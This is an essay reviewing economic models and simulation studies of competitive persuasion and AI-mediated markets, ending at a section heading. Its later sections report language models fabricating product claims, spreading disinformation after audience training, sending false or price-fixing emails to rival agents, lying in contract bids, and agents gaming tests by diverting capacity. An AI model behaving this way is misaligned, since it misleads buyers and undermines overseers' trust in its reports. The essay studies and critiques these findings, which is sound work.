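Creane and Manduchi (2019), in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets*, found that in markets with a very large number of small firms, firms always advertise too little. A customer who has seen several adverts usually knows of a close substitute, which keeps margins low. The result requires each customer a firm reaches to have at least an even chance of also seeing a rival's advert. Otherwise firms would prefer to charge a monopoly price to people who know of no alternative.

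Better targeting is separate from lower cost. Bagwell describes a model by Roy in which two firms can choose exactly who sees their adverts. They divide the public between them so that everyone gets just one advert. No advertising is wasted, but nobody can compare prices, so both firms charge the most that customers would pay. If AI targeting works like this, the audience gains nothing even though the firms aren't wasting money competing with each other.

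Many adverts contain no facts. Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even these can inform people. In his account, the firms with the best offers gain most from being noticed because their customers come back, so heavy advertising is a sign of a good product. But a firm that sells something shoddy may have lower costs and so earn more on each sale. AI may also weaken the sign, since an advert can now look expensive without costing much to make.

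### When competition brings out the truth

Even a firm that never lies can choose what to leave out. The usual defence of free speech and of trials with opposing lawyers is that one side will reveal what the other hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is true for persuaders who can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Buyers can sometimes learn the truth from a single persuader. Suppose a mattress firm has a durability score from 1 to 10, and buyers know the score exists. A firm with a 10 will publish it. Buyers then know that a silent firm has at most a 9, so a firm with a 9 publishes too, and so on down the scale. This works only if buyers know what evidence exists, know what the firm wants them to believe, and treat silence with suspicion.

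If buyers are less sophisticated, competition among persuaders can partly make up for it, but only if, whatever the truth is, at least one persuader wants it known and can prove it. Two mattress firms meet this condition on the question of whose mattress lasts longer, because their interests are opposed. But if both have found that mattresses last 15 years and both advise replacing them after eight, neither wants the truth known. Adding a third mattress firm wouldn't help, though a consumer group might. And if AI can produce a fake test report that buyers can't tell from a real one, buyers can no longer verify the evidence, so the result doesn't apply.

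Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, modeled persuaders who don't know the truth in advance but choose what the audience will find out, as a drug company does when it designs a trial. They showed that competition can in general increase or reduce the information revealed, and gave the exact condition under which rivals never reveal less than they would if they colluded. The condition is that, whatever the others reveal, each persuader can produce on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together.

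Suppose the rivals had settled on an outcome less informative than the one they would have chosen by colluding. At least one of them would prefer the more informative outcome and, under the condition, could bring it about alone. So they can't have settled on the less informative one.

The condition fails when each persuader holds only part of the answer. Say one firm sells mattresses, another sells bed frames, and buyers need to know whether they fit together. If each measurement is useless without the other, a firm gains nothing by publishing alone, so both may stay silent even though both would sell more if they published together. Even when the condition holds, persuaders can still hide facts that they would all rather hide, and competition may reveal different facts than collusion would, rather than more facts.

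Other results are more favourable to competition. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar persuaders compete for one customer by revealing how good their own offers are. Each reveals more as the number of persuaders grows, and in the limit they reveal everything. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

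In all these models the audience knows how to interpret the evidence it receives. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam dropped that assumption in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). Everyone in their model has already seen the facts, which persuaders can explain but not change. The audience adopts whichever explanation makes the facts look most likely, given what it believed before.

Suppose a buyer thinks a mattress is equally likely to be good or bad, then sees a run of bad reviews. In truth, a good mattress has a 10% chance of such a run and a bad one has a 60% chance. Under the correct explanation, the reviews therefore have an overall probability of 35%, and a buyer who accepts it should think the mattress has only a 14% chance of being good.

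With no competition, the seller can do much better than that. It might say that rivals attack good mattresses with fake reviews and leave bad ones alone, so a good mattress was certain to get such a run and a bad one never would. This story gives the reviews a probability of 50%, higher than the true explanation does, and the buyer becomes certain that the mattress is good. To defeat it, a rival has to say that every mattress gets a run like this sooner or later, because the true explanation fits the reviews less well than the seller's story. The rival's explanation makes the reviews 100% likely, so no other can fit better, but it also makes them useless for judging quality. The buyer goes back to thinking there is a 50% chance that the mattress is good. The rival would like to push that figure lower, but the seller could then use the same explanation to bring it back up.

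Competition has saved the buyer from the worst error but has also made the evidence useless. This trade-off is general, because an explanation that makes the facts inevitable gives nobody a reason to change their mind. It arises only if persuaders can offer any explanation they like and the audience judges them solely by how well they fit the facts. A buyer who distrusts stories made up after the event, or who knows how often good mattresses get bad reviews, is harder to mislead.

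Schwartzstein and Sunderam also found that a persuader does better by privately giving different people different explanations, because a single public explanation has to convince everybody. Writing a separate explanation for each customer used to cost too much to be worth doing for a product like a mattress, but a language model can now do it for almost nothing.

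## Models in which each AI serves its user and the market can still do worse

An AI that writes a separate sales pitch for every customer may be doing exactly what the seller using it wants, but that doesn't necessarily align it with society. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call alignment with the user "direct" and alignment with society "social".

In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a system that recommends posts to maximise engagement on a social network, and the users become more polarised. If this dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the failure is one of social alignment, even though the software could be the same, because the system is doing what he wants.

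### Is taking a rival's customers a harm?

Suppose one of two mattress firms has an AI assistant that writes only truthful adverts, and every sale it wins comes from the other firm. The rival's loss is an external cost, but Korinek and Balwit don't think this makes the assistant misaligned with society. They consider two corporations whose AI systems take market share from each other, and conclude that this is acceptable as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law. A rule against harming competitors would also forbid making a better mattress, since that takes sales from rivals too.

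Even if every advert is true, the answer depends on the buyers. When cheaper adverts helped people compare a soft mattress with a hard one, the firms lost $20 per customer and customers gained $67, so the assistant would pass. It would fail if it only added to the 50 million extra messages that each wasted five cents' worth of somebody's time.

Making one firm's assistant more public-spirited wouldn't solve the problem. In the first mattress example, if both firms had the $5 million tool and one firm's assistant persuaded it to cancel its subscription, that firm would lose $5 million and its rival would gain $10 million. The firms would be better off in total, but nobody would buy such an assistant. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes institutions that change the payoffs in such dilemmas.

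Korinek and Balwit also look to rules that apply to every operator. They prefer taxes to bans for activities that do some good but that people would otherwise do too much of. They also expect society to need new norms as AI gets better at manipulating consumers. A tax on all advertising would be poorly targeted, since it would also discourage adverts that help people compare prices.

### An accurate shortlist can leave a shopper worse off

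AI can also work for the buyer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. A shopping platform hosts two of them and earns commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers see only those two, but AI lets them get the third as well.

The AI comes in two forms, and both have exact information on how much each shopper would pay for quality. An assistant shortlists the two products that offer the shopper the best value, and the shopper chooses between them. An agent selects the best product, and the shopper only approves the purchase. Neither favours products that earn commission. Sellers set their prices knowing which form shoppers use.

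The shoppers focus too much on whichever attribute, price or quality, differs more between the two products in percentage terms. In every equilibrium without AI or with the assistant, that attribute is price. A product of quality q and price p is worth θq − p to a shopper who would pay θ for each point of quality, but when comparing two products, the shopper sees it as worth δθq − p, where δ is between a half and one.

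The numbers in this example are calculated from the paper's formulas and are not data. The products are three online language courses, because the model assumes that an extra copy costs nothing to make. Courses A, B and C have qualities of 20, 11 and 10 points, and the platform hosts A and C. The amount shoppers would pay for a point of quality is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and δ is 0.7.

| | No AI | Assistant | Agent |
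|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $400 | $325 | $465 |
| Price of B | not on offer | $20 | $29 |
| Price of C | $100 | $9 | $13 |
| Average surplus per shopper | $641 | $717 | $642 |
| Surplus of a shopper who would pay $45 a point | $500 | $475 | $466 |

Surplus is what a purchase is really worth to the shopper minus its price. For the shopper in the last row, A is worth $900 and C is worth $450. Without AI, she discounts the worth of both by 30%, so she expects a gain of $230 from A and $215 from C. She buys A, and her real gain is $500.

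With the assistant, prices fall and she gets a shortlist of A and B. The shortlist is correct, because A would now give her $575, B $475 and C $441. But after her usual discount, A looks like a gain of $305 and B a gain of $326, so she buys B. She ends up $25 worse off than she was without AI, even though A, the course she used to buy, is now $75 cheaper.

About 5.5% of shoppers make this harmful switch and lose between $6 and $56 each, but nobody else loses. Those who still buy A save $75, most of C's former customers get a slightly better course for much less, and some people who bought nothing can now afford C. Shoppers gain $77 on average.

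Guo and colleagues call the harmful switch an alignment paradox. They prove that when the platform hosts A and C, the assistant always raises total consumer surplus, provided the model has a stable set of prices. If the platform hosts A and B instead, the assistant can raise or lower total surplus. The seller of B may leave bargain hunters to C and keep its price high for everyone else. A then faces less competition, and both hosted products become more expensive. Total surplus can still rise if B is close enough to C in quality, because people who trade down to C then lose little and people who trade up to A gain a lot.

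The agent prevents the shopper's mistake but doesn't guarantee a better result. Without AI, shoppers focused too much on price, which kept prices down. The agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of A can charge $465. At that price B is the best choice for the shopper in the last row, but she ends up with $34 less than before. In this illustration, nearly all of the average shopper's gain disappears too. When the platform hosts A and C, shoppers as a group gain from the agent only if B is good enough.

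The platform has a reason to prefer the agent, because its commission falls in proportion to the hosted products' revenue. In the illustration, the assistant reduces that revenue by 34% and the agent reduces it by only 6%. Guo and colleagues find that this preference holds generally in their model. So even when both designs are honest, an honest platform may choose the one that helps shoppers less.

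The paradox also depends on the assistant not anticipating how people will misread its shortlist. If it had shown our shopper only A, she would have gained $575 at the same prices. Guo and colleagues suggest studying an assistant that does anticipate this, but sellers would then change their prices again.

### Platforms and sellers that learn to exploit a shopping agent

The platform in that model never interferes with the AI's ranking, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one that can. Six sellers offer products of different quality, and a shopping agent buys on consumers' behalf. The platform learns by trial and error how much sellers' payments should affect the order of products on the page. Sellers learn how much to pay and how far to tune their descriptions to sway the agent. The agent follows a fixed formula that adds bonuses for a high position,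 a badge or a tuned description.

Affonso compared the results with a market in which the platform ranks products by quality and sellers describe them honestly:

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, so more than half of the harm comes from the combination. When the platform ranks by quality, the best sellers earn the most on each sale and can afford the most work on their descriptions, which steers the agent towards good products. When payments decide the ranking, a seller with a poor product can buy a place at the top, where a tuned description also has more influence. The worst seller's share of purchases rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

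The platform and the sellers never communicate, and each responds only to its own results. Affonso calls this collusion because both profit from the same weakness in the agent, and "vertical" because they are at different levels of the market. The word "collusion" is a little misleading because the sellers' own profits fall, which makes them more like the mattress firms than a cartel.

The platform's ranking rule matters most. In a separate test with the rule held fixed, sellers' learning helped consumers even when payments carried two-thirds of the weight in the ranking. It harmed them only when payments alone decided the order, reducing consumer surplus by 69%.

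These figures are not a forecast. Affonso based the agent's biases on tests of real shopping agents, including one in which they chose from the top half of a page 77% of the time, but no language model took part in the simulation. Without the bonuses, the simulated agent is also only about 6% more likely to pick the best product than the worst, so consumers' results depend almost entirely on the order of the page. When Affonso removed the biases, the extra harm from the combination fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7, so better agents would remove most of this particular problem.

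### How competition could correct flawed AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) make a serious case for optimism in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which examines whether a user can do well when every available AI has the wrong goals. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell its own drug.

Suppose two companies each sell a drug, and each drug is right for half of patients. The right drug is worth 10 to the patient and the wrong one is worth 4. Each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its drug or minus 3 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. Neither company's interests fully match the patient's, but the average of their payoffs equals the patient's benefit because the plus 3 and minus 3 cancel.

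Now suppose that both AIs withhold their information and the doctor prescribes the first company's drug to everybody. Patients get 7 on average, the first company gets 10 and the second gets 4. If the second company's AI instead reports truthfully, the doctor prescribes the right drug every time, patients get 10, and the companies split sales evenly. The second company's payoff rises from 4 to 10, so withholding by both AIs is not an equilibrium.

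The general proof works in the same way. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, give or take a constant, is always within ε of the user's payoff. If the user were doing more than 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, an honest AI would raise that weighted average, whichever company offered it. At least one company must then gain by being honest. In any equilibrium, therefore,

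user's payoff ≥ payoff with a perfectly aligned AI − 2ε

This version of the result requires that a single honest AI could lead the user to the best decision, regardless of what the others say. It also requires the user to know how each AI behaves and to make the best use of it. The first requirement is unnecessary in another version, where the user tries all the AIs and then uses only the one that helps most.

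The result is weaker when companies share a bias. If both drug companies also gain an amount b whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, that motive doesn't cancel out. With equal weights, the smallest possible ε is then b/2, so the formula allows the patient to lose as much as b. The same problem arises with the two mattress firms, which both want people to replace their mattresses after eight years.

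Collina and colleagues tested how often an average of flawed AIs comes close to what a person wants. In one experiment, they reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different judges of ethical dilemmas. The best weighted average matched the original judge much better than any single one did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with language models' answers to opinion polls. These results are good evidence about errors that point in different directions, such as those from imperfect training, but weaker evidence about commercial motives, which may all point the same way.

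A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), extends the model to many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their AIs to each user, a similar condition ensures that every user does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. But if each company must offer everyone the same AI, there can be equilibria in which the AIs reveal nothing useful. A company may withhold information that would lead one user to a choice it likes, because the same information would lead another user to a choice it dislikes.

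This is almost the reverse of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's finding that a persuader does better by privately giving people different explanations. The results differ because their audience accepts whichever explanation fits the facts best, while the users in Collina and colleagues' model interpret everything correctly and can go to a competitor.

### Prices as a restraint on misaligned agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, looks at a different way markets might restrain AI, using a model that doesn't involve persuasion. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents that care about both profit and a score their owners don't value. The agents divert some of the capacity to raising that score, for example by passing a test without doing the work it was meant to check.

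Falling wages discourage agents from diverting AI capacity. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return capacity to useful work.

A shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that more diversion across the economy makes a general disaster more likely, and that a disaster would destroy business income but not affect the agents' scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect a lower return from honest work, so they divert more themselves. With one set of assumed figures, the economy could settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect of each other. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable. When Pinter asked language models for plausible figures,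 their central answers implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, though this is very weak evidence.

Something similar could happen in advertising. If deceptive adverts led people to distrust all adverts, honest ones would earn less and firms would have less reason to stay honest. But this is only an analogy, and Pinter's results are not evidence that it happens in advertising.

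### Where the assumptions differ

The optimistic and pessimistic models differ mainly in what they assume about the user. In Collina and colleagues' model, users know how each AI behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. In Guo and colleagues' model, shoppers misjudge an accurate shortlist, and in Affonso's, the agent mistakes a high position for a good product. Tests of AI shopping agents can measure how common that mistake is, and El and Zou's experiment with simulated customers and voters is relevant to whether competing AIs become more honest or less.

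The models also differ in whether the parties' motives offset each other. One drug company's sale is another's loss, so one of them gains by telling the truth. In Affonso's model, the platform and sellers can both earn more when the agent chooses badly. Consumers there also have no second platform to move to, whereas Collina and colleagues' users can always switch to a more helpful AI. A rival platform that ranked by quality might win Affonso's consumers back, but only if they could tell that its recommendations were better.

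The models also differ in how they treat prices. In Guo and colleagues' model and in Pinter's, much of the result comes from prices, because a change in how AI behaves also changes what people pay or earn. In Collina and colleagues' models nobody sets a price, so good advice can't make the recommended product more expensive.

Finally, Collina and colleagues count only how well each user's own decision turns out. They leave out harm to other people, which is the subject of *The Two Genie Game* (2026), where a genie wins approval by granting wishes at the rest of the village's expense. They also leave out the cost of competing. Two mattress firms could both give every buyer perfect advice and still spend $50 million a year competing to be the one that gives it.

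## Simulated markets in which language models compete to persuade

Formal models have to assume how an AI and its audience will behave. Several research groups have instead put language models into simulated markets, usually with other language models as the customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less truthful. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competitions that push everyone in them to give up something they value.

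### Training a model to win sales, votes and likes

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay true to the source in all three tasks. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

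A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. El and Zou print two as examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item and the audience voted. In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, the model then trained on the message with more votes and on the reasoning that had led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the messages, so that it might learn why a pitch had worked. El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. Text feedback had these results:

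| Task and type of misconduct | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's misconduct | Llama's win rate | Llama's misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
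| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The win rate is the trained model's share of the audience's choices, so 50% is a tie. The misconduct columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic by pairing a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which a trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. Total sales couldn't rise, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o ran the check for deception three times, and the whole difference came from one run. In the other two, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

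Some of the abstract's pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. In sales, both numbers are from Llama, but the 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. In elections, the 4.9-point gain is from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama with text feedback increased disinformation by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%, so the mismatch doesn't always exaggerate the harm. The social media numbers are all from Qwen with text feedback.

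Qwen's social media result is much more reliable than Llama's sales result. Its posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, and three runs of the check gave nearly the same result. But Llama won more likes while its disinformation fell. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with rejection fine-tuning, yet its win rate was only 50.1%. So gaining an audience and becoming less truthful can each happen without the other.

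Misconduct can't explain most of the gains. Even if every flagged pitch from the trained Llama had won every vote, those pitches would account for only 1.3 points of its 5.9-point gain in sales. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. The trade-off between honesty and success is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, since a seller might be able to filter out the false claims and keep most of the gain.

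The checks are also rough. The disinformation check flags any number that isn't in the source, even a true one, and misses false statements without numbers. El and Zou describe one real error, a post that put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, at 80 when the article said at least 78. The populism check looks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and it flagged about a quarter of campaign statements before any training. El and Zou defend counting such language as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but many voters would consider some of it ordinary campaigning. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

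El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. The participants favoured the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou's significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although the same people judged the same few products. The result is still good evidence that the simulated audience's preferences among sales pitches resembled people's. It is not evidence that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would contain a misrepresentation.

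When El and Zou replaced the characters with short demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city, the models still gained votes. Across both models and both methods, populism rose by an average of 19.3% and sales misrepresentation by 18.0%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases. The increases in populism and sales misrepresentation are therefore more robust than the others.

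### Competition or the wish to please?

A model trained on an audience's choices isn't necessarily competing in a market. A monopolist could train one this way to get more people to open its emails. In El and Zou's training, both messages in each pair came from the same model. No rival changed its strategy in response, nobody set a price and no customer came back. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on ratings of single messages, so it can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of being trained to please an audience.

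Tests against an untrained model measure the effect of training when only one competitor adopts it. El and Zou also let the two trained versions of each model compete, which gives a hint of the effect when every competitor adopts it. In sales, each trained Llama beat the untrained one by about six points, but the gap was only half a point when the trained versions faced each other. Their gains nearly cancelled, while both had slightly higher rates of misrepresentation than before training. This matches the mattress sellers' dilemma, although the harm here is small. The two trained Qwens were 3.6 points apart on social media, so a better training method can still give an advantage. A rival could copy that method with little computing, since each training run took only one or two hours on a single chip.

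*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying competition itself. Yang and colleagues built a market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, with language models as the merchants. Each merchant was given its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote a listing. An added attribute counted as fabricated if the full catalogue record didn't support it. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals' and rose sharply when several merchants listed the same products. Honest listings for the same product are nearly identical, so inventing a feature is an easy way to stand out.

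Under this pressure, between 63% and 80% of the attributes that models added were fabricated, even though they were instructed to be honest. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about losing reputation reduced fabrication much, and only in the two closed models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the attributes counted as fabricated may have been true but missing from the catalogue, and the prompts pushed the models hard to win. Still, this is more direct evidence than El and Zou's that competition makes sales talk less truthful.

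### Frontier models alone and among rivals

Small models might behave differently from the strongest ones. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models, typically four, each run a vending machine business at the same location for a year. Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. The models set prices, order stock, sell to the same pool of customers and can email one another. They were told to run a profitable business and were given no instructions about honesty.

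Twelve of the 13 models had also run the business alone, so each can be compared with itself. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 among rivals. Nine models earned less with competitors and three earned slightly more, and the biggest falls were among the most capable models. How long the businesses survived did not change consistently.

The lower profits don't measure waste. Businesses that share customers would each expect to sell less, and if they also cut prices to compete, customers benefit. Li and colleagues didn't attribute the fall in profits to dishonest emails. They compared profit and survival, not honesty, so their results don't show whether having rivals makes a model less honest.

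The simulations show how often competing models send their rivals dishonest or anticompetitive emails. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,583 emails, and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. When two models from other families classified the emails, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years, and a model's profit rank when it ran the business alone didn't predict how many it sent.

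About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, and about 21% tried to arrange collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Such an agreement would let the sellers escape the prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. The false claims mostly misled other sellers, so they are weak evidence of what the models would tell the public.

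Many of these false claims may have been mistakes. Most concerned past payments or deliveries, and the models rarely checked their records just before sending an email. The main judge found no confirmed intention to mislead in the reasoning summaries available for 131 of the false claims. But such summaries can be incomplete, and another 69 emails that looked harmless came with reasoning that showed deliberate misrepresentation.

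A model was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same competitor. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a 12% chance into about 18%. The link remained when Li and colleagues compared each model only with itself, though this doesn't prove that one email caused the other. Models also sent more misaligned emails when their stock was low, but this link was weaker when the other judges labelled the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect, and misaligned emails became less common as the year went on. If bad conduct spreads between competitors, testing a model on its own could understate the problem.

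### Sellers that adapt

In Vending-Bench Arena, a model's starting instructions stay the same all year. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets models rewrite theirs. Two bidders compete for a contract, and GPT-4o, as the client, reads their proposals and picks one. In the paper's example, the client has $5,000 and needs a website within 14 days. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bid from either would fail one of the client's requirements.

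After five rounds of bidding, one of the bidders reflected on the results and rewrote its strategy once. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of bids with at least one falsehood was already so high that it rose only from 84–94% to 90–98%, but false claims took up more of the conversation.

This is another one-adopter effect, since the other bidder didn't rewrite anything. The starting win rates are also puzzling, because the two bidders' rates add up to no more than 16% for any model, even though the client was instructed to choose one of them. Part of the increase may therefore come from the client starting to make a choice at all. Models instructed to improve without lying also did well. One version of Gemini won every contract in a smaller test, although GPT-4o still found falsehoods in about 40% of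 turns by models given these instructions. The experiment shows that models readily make false claims when the truth would lose them the contract, but it doesn't show that lying is the only strategy that wins.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that untrained models gained nothing from misleading each other. The models bargained as buyer and seller over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and in some rounds only one of them knew the other's limit. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 as a "fair price". On a scale where 0 is outright lying, 1 is misleading and 2 is keeping quiet, the informed side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average. Yet the uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade. The informed side gave way to its uninformed partner's high demands, although game theory predicts that the informed side would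 get the larger share.

The models became stronger negotiators but less honest when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained them to earn more from bargaining. Training the buyer and the seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains below those of the untrained pair. Every deal in this game creates the same total gain whatever the price, so the loss comes from deals the pair failed to make. This harmful result is closer to a real effect of everyone adopting AI than anything in El and Zou's experiment. But a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, unlike two firms competing for the same customer.

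Markets can also change how AI behaves without any model trying to win. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions. Altered versions of profitable copies replaced those that went bankrupt. The models had no access to the payment rules, no feedback and no memory.

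When the market fined models for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged them only for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, with no fine for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market had selected for short answers, and models that wrote less also did worse at the sums. In a comparison group with no market, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could have been chance. The experiment didn't involve persuasion, but it suggests that competition can make AI much more or much less accurate, depending on whether sellers lose money for mistakes. A market where customers can't tell true adverts from false ones is more like the market that charged only for tokens.

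### Guarantees, ratings and penalties

A platform could make false claims costly for sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o. A good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller that sells a poor product as a good one earns $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one, and the buyer loses $4.

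In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also back a claim with a guarantee of $8. A buyer who suspected a false claim could pay $1 to challenge it and received the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating under the guarantee earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when p is above 1/4.

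| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The guarantee cut the share of deceptive sales from 13% to 3%, and both sides were better off. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with language models as sellers and people as buyers also found less cheating with a guarantee.

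But this was not a fair test of ratings. Buyers had enough money to buy everything and did, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. For the same reason, a seller could have cheated without offering a guarantee and still sold its whole stock. Lei and colleagues recognise both points. The fall in cheating therefore reflects how GPT-4o responded to the rules more than which behaviour was most profitable.

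Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about financial pressures. With the guarantee in place, sellers made no deceptive sales after a message about higher platform fees and an average of 1.0 after one about debts. After a message saying that competitors had cut their prices by 18–25%, they made 8.0 deceptive sales, not far below the 9.8 in the market with ratings only. Lei and colleagues concluded that a price war weakens the guarantee by reducing the profits from honest sales.

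The experiment doesn't really support that explanation. The message described a price war, but prices were fixed, everything sold and no seller's choice affected another's profit. Even a real cut in the price of good products would reduce the profit from honest and deceptive sales equally, so cheating would still stop paying when p is above a quarter, as long as the guarantee stayed at $8 and honest sellers could still make a profit. The difference could also be chance, since there were only five runs of each version and the results varied widely between them. The pressure messages weren't associated with more cheating overall, either. In markets with ratings only, where the sellers could also now talk to each other, deceptive sales were far below the original 45.8 after every message.

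A guarantee requires someone to find out whether a claim was false. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round, a seller's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is the share the platform tolerates and c sets the general severity. In their simulation, an honest seller gets complaints from about 5% of customers and τ is 7.5%, so it pays no penalty. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as costly for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The reason is that customers check a trusted seller's claims less often, so each complaint is a sign of more deception.

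Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint. The rule protected customers by taking business away from sellers with many complaints, but on its own it barely changed what those sellers wrote. They fabricated much less only when they also received a note, after each fall in their score, with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused it. In a version that kept the lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones.

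A platform can impose the penalty, but usually only the seller can add a note to its AI's instructions. An assistant with such a note could pay for itself, unlike the public-spirited mattress assistant that nobody would buy, because a seller with fewer complaints keeps more sales. The rule also depends on misled customers complaining noticeably more often than satisfied ones, which is plausible for a product that breaks but less so for a food supplement that was never clinically tested.

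### What simulated customers leave out

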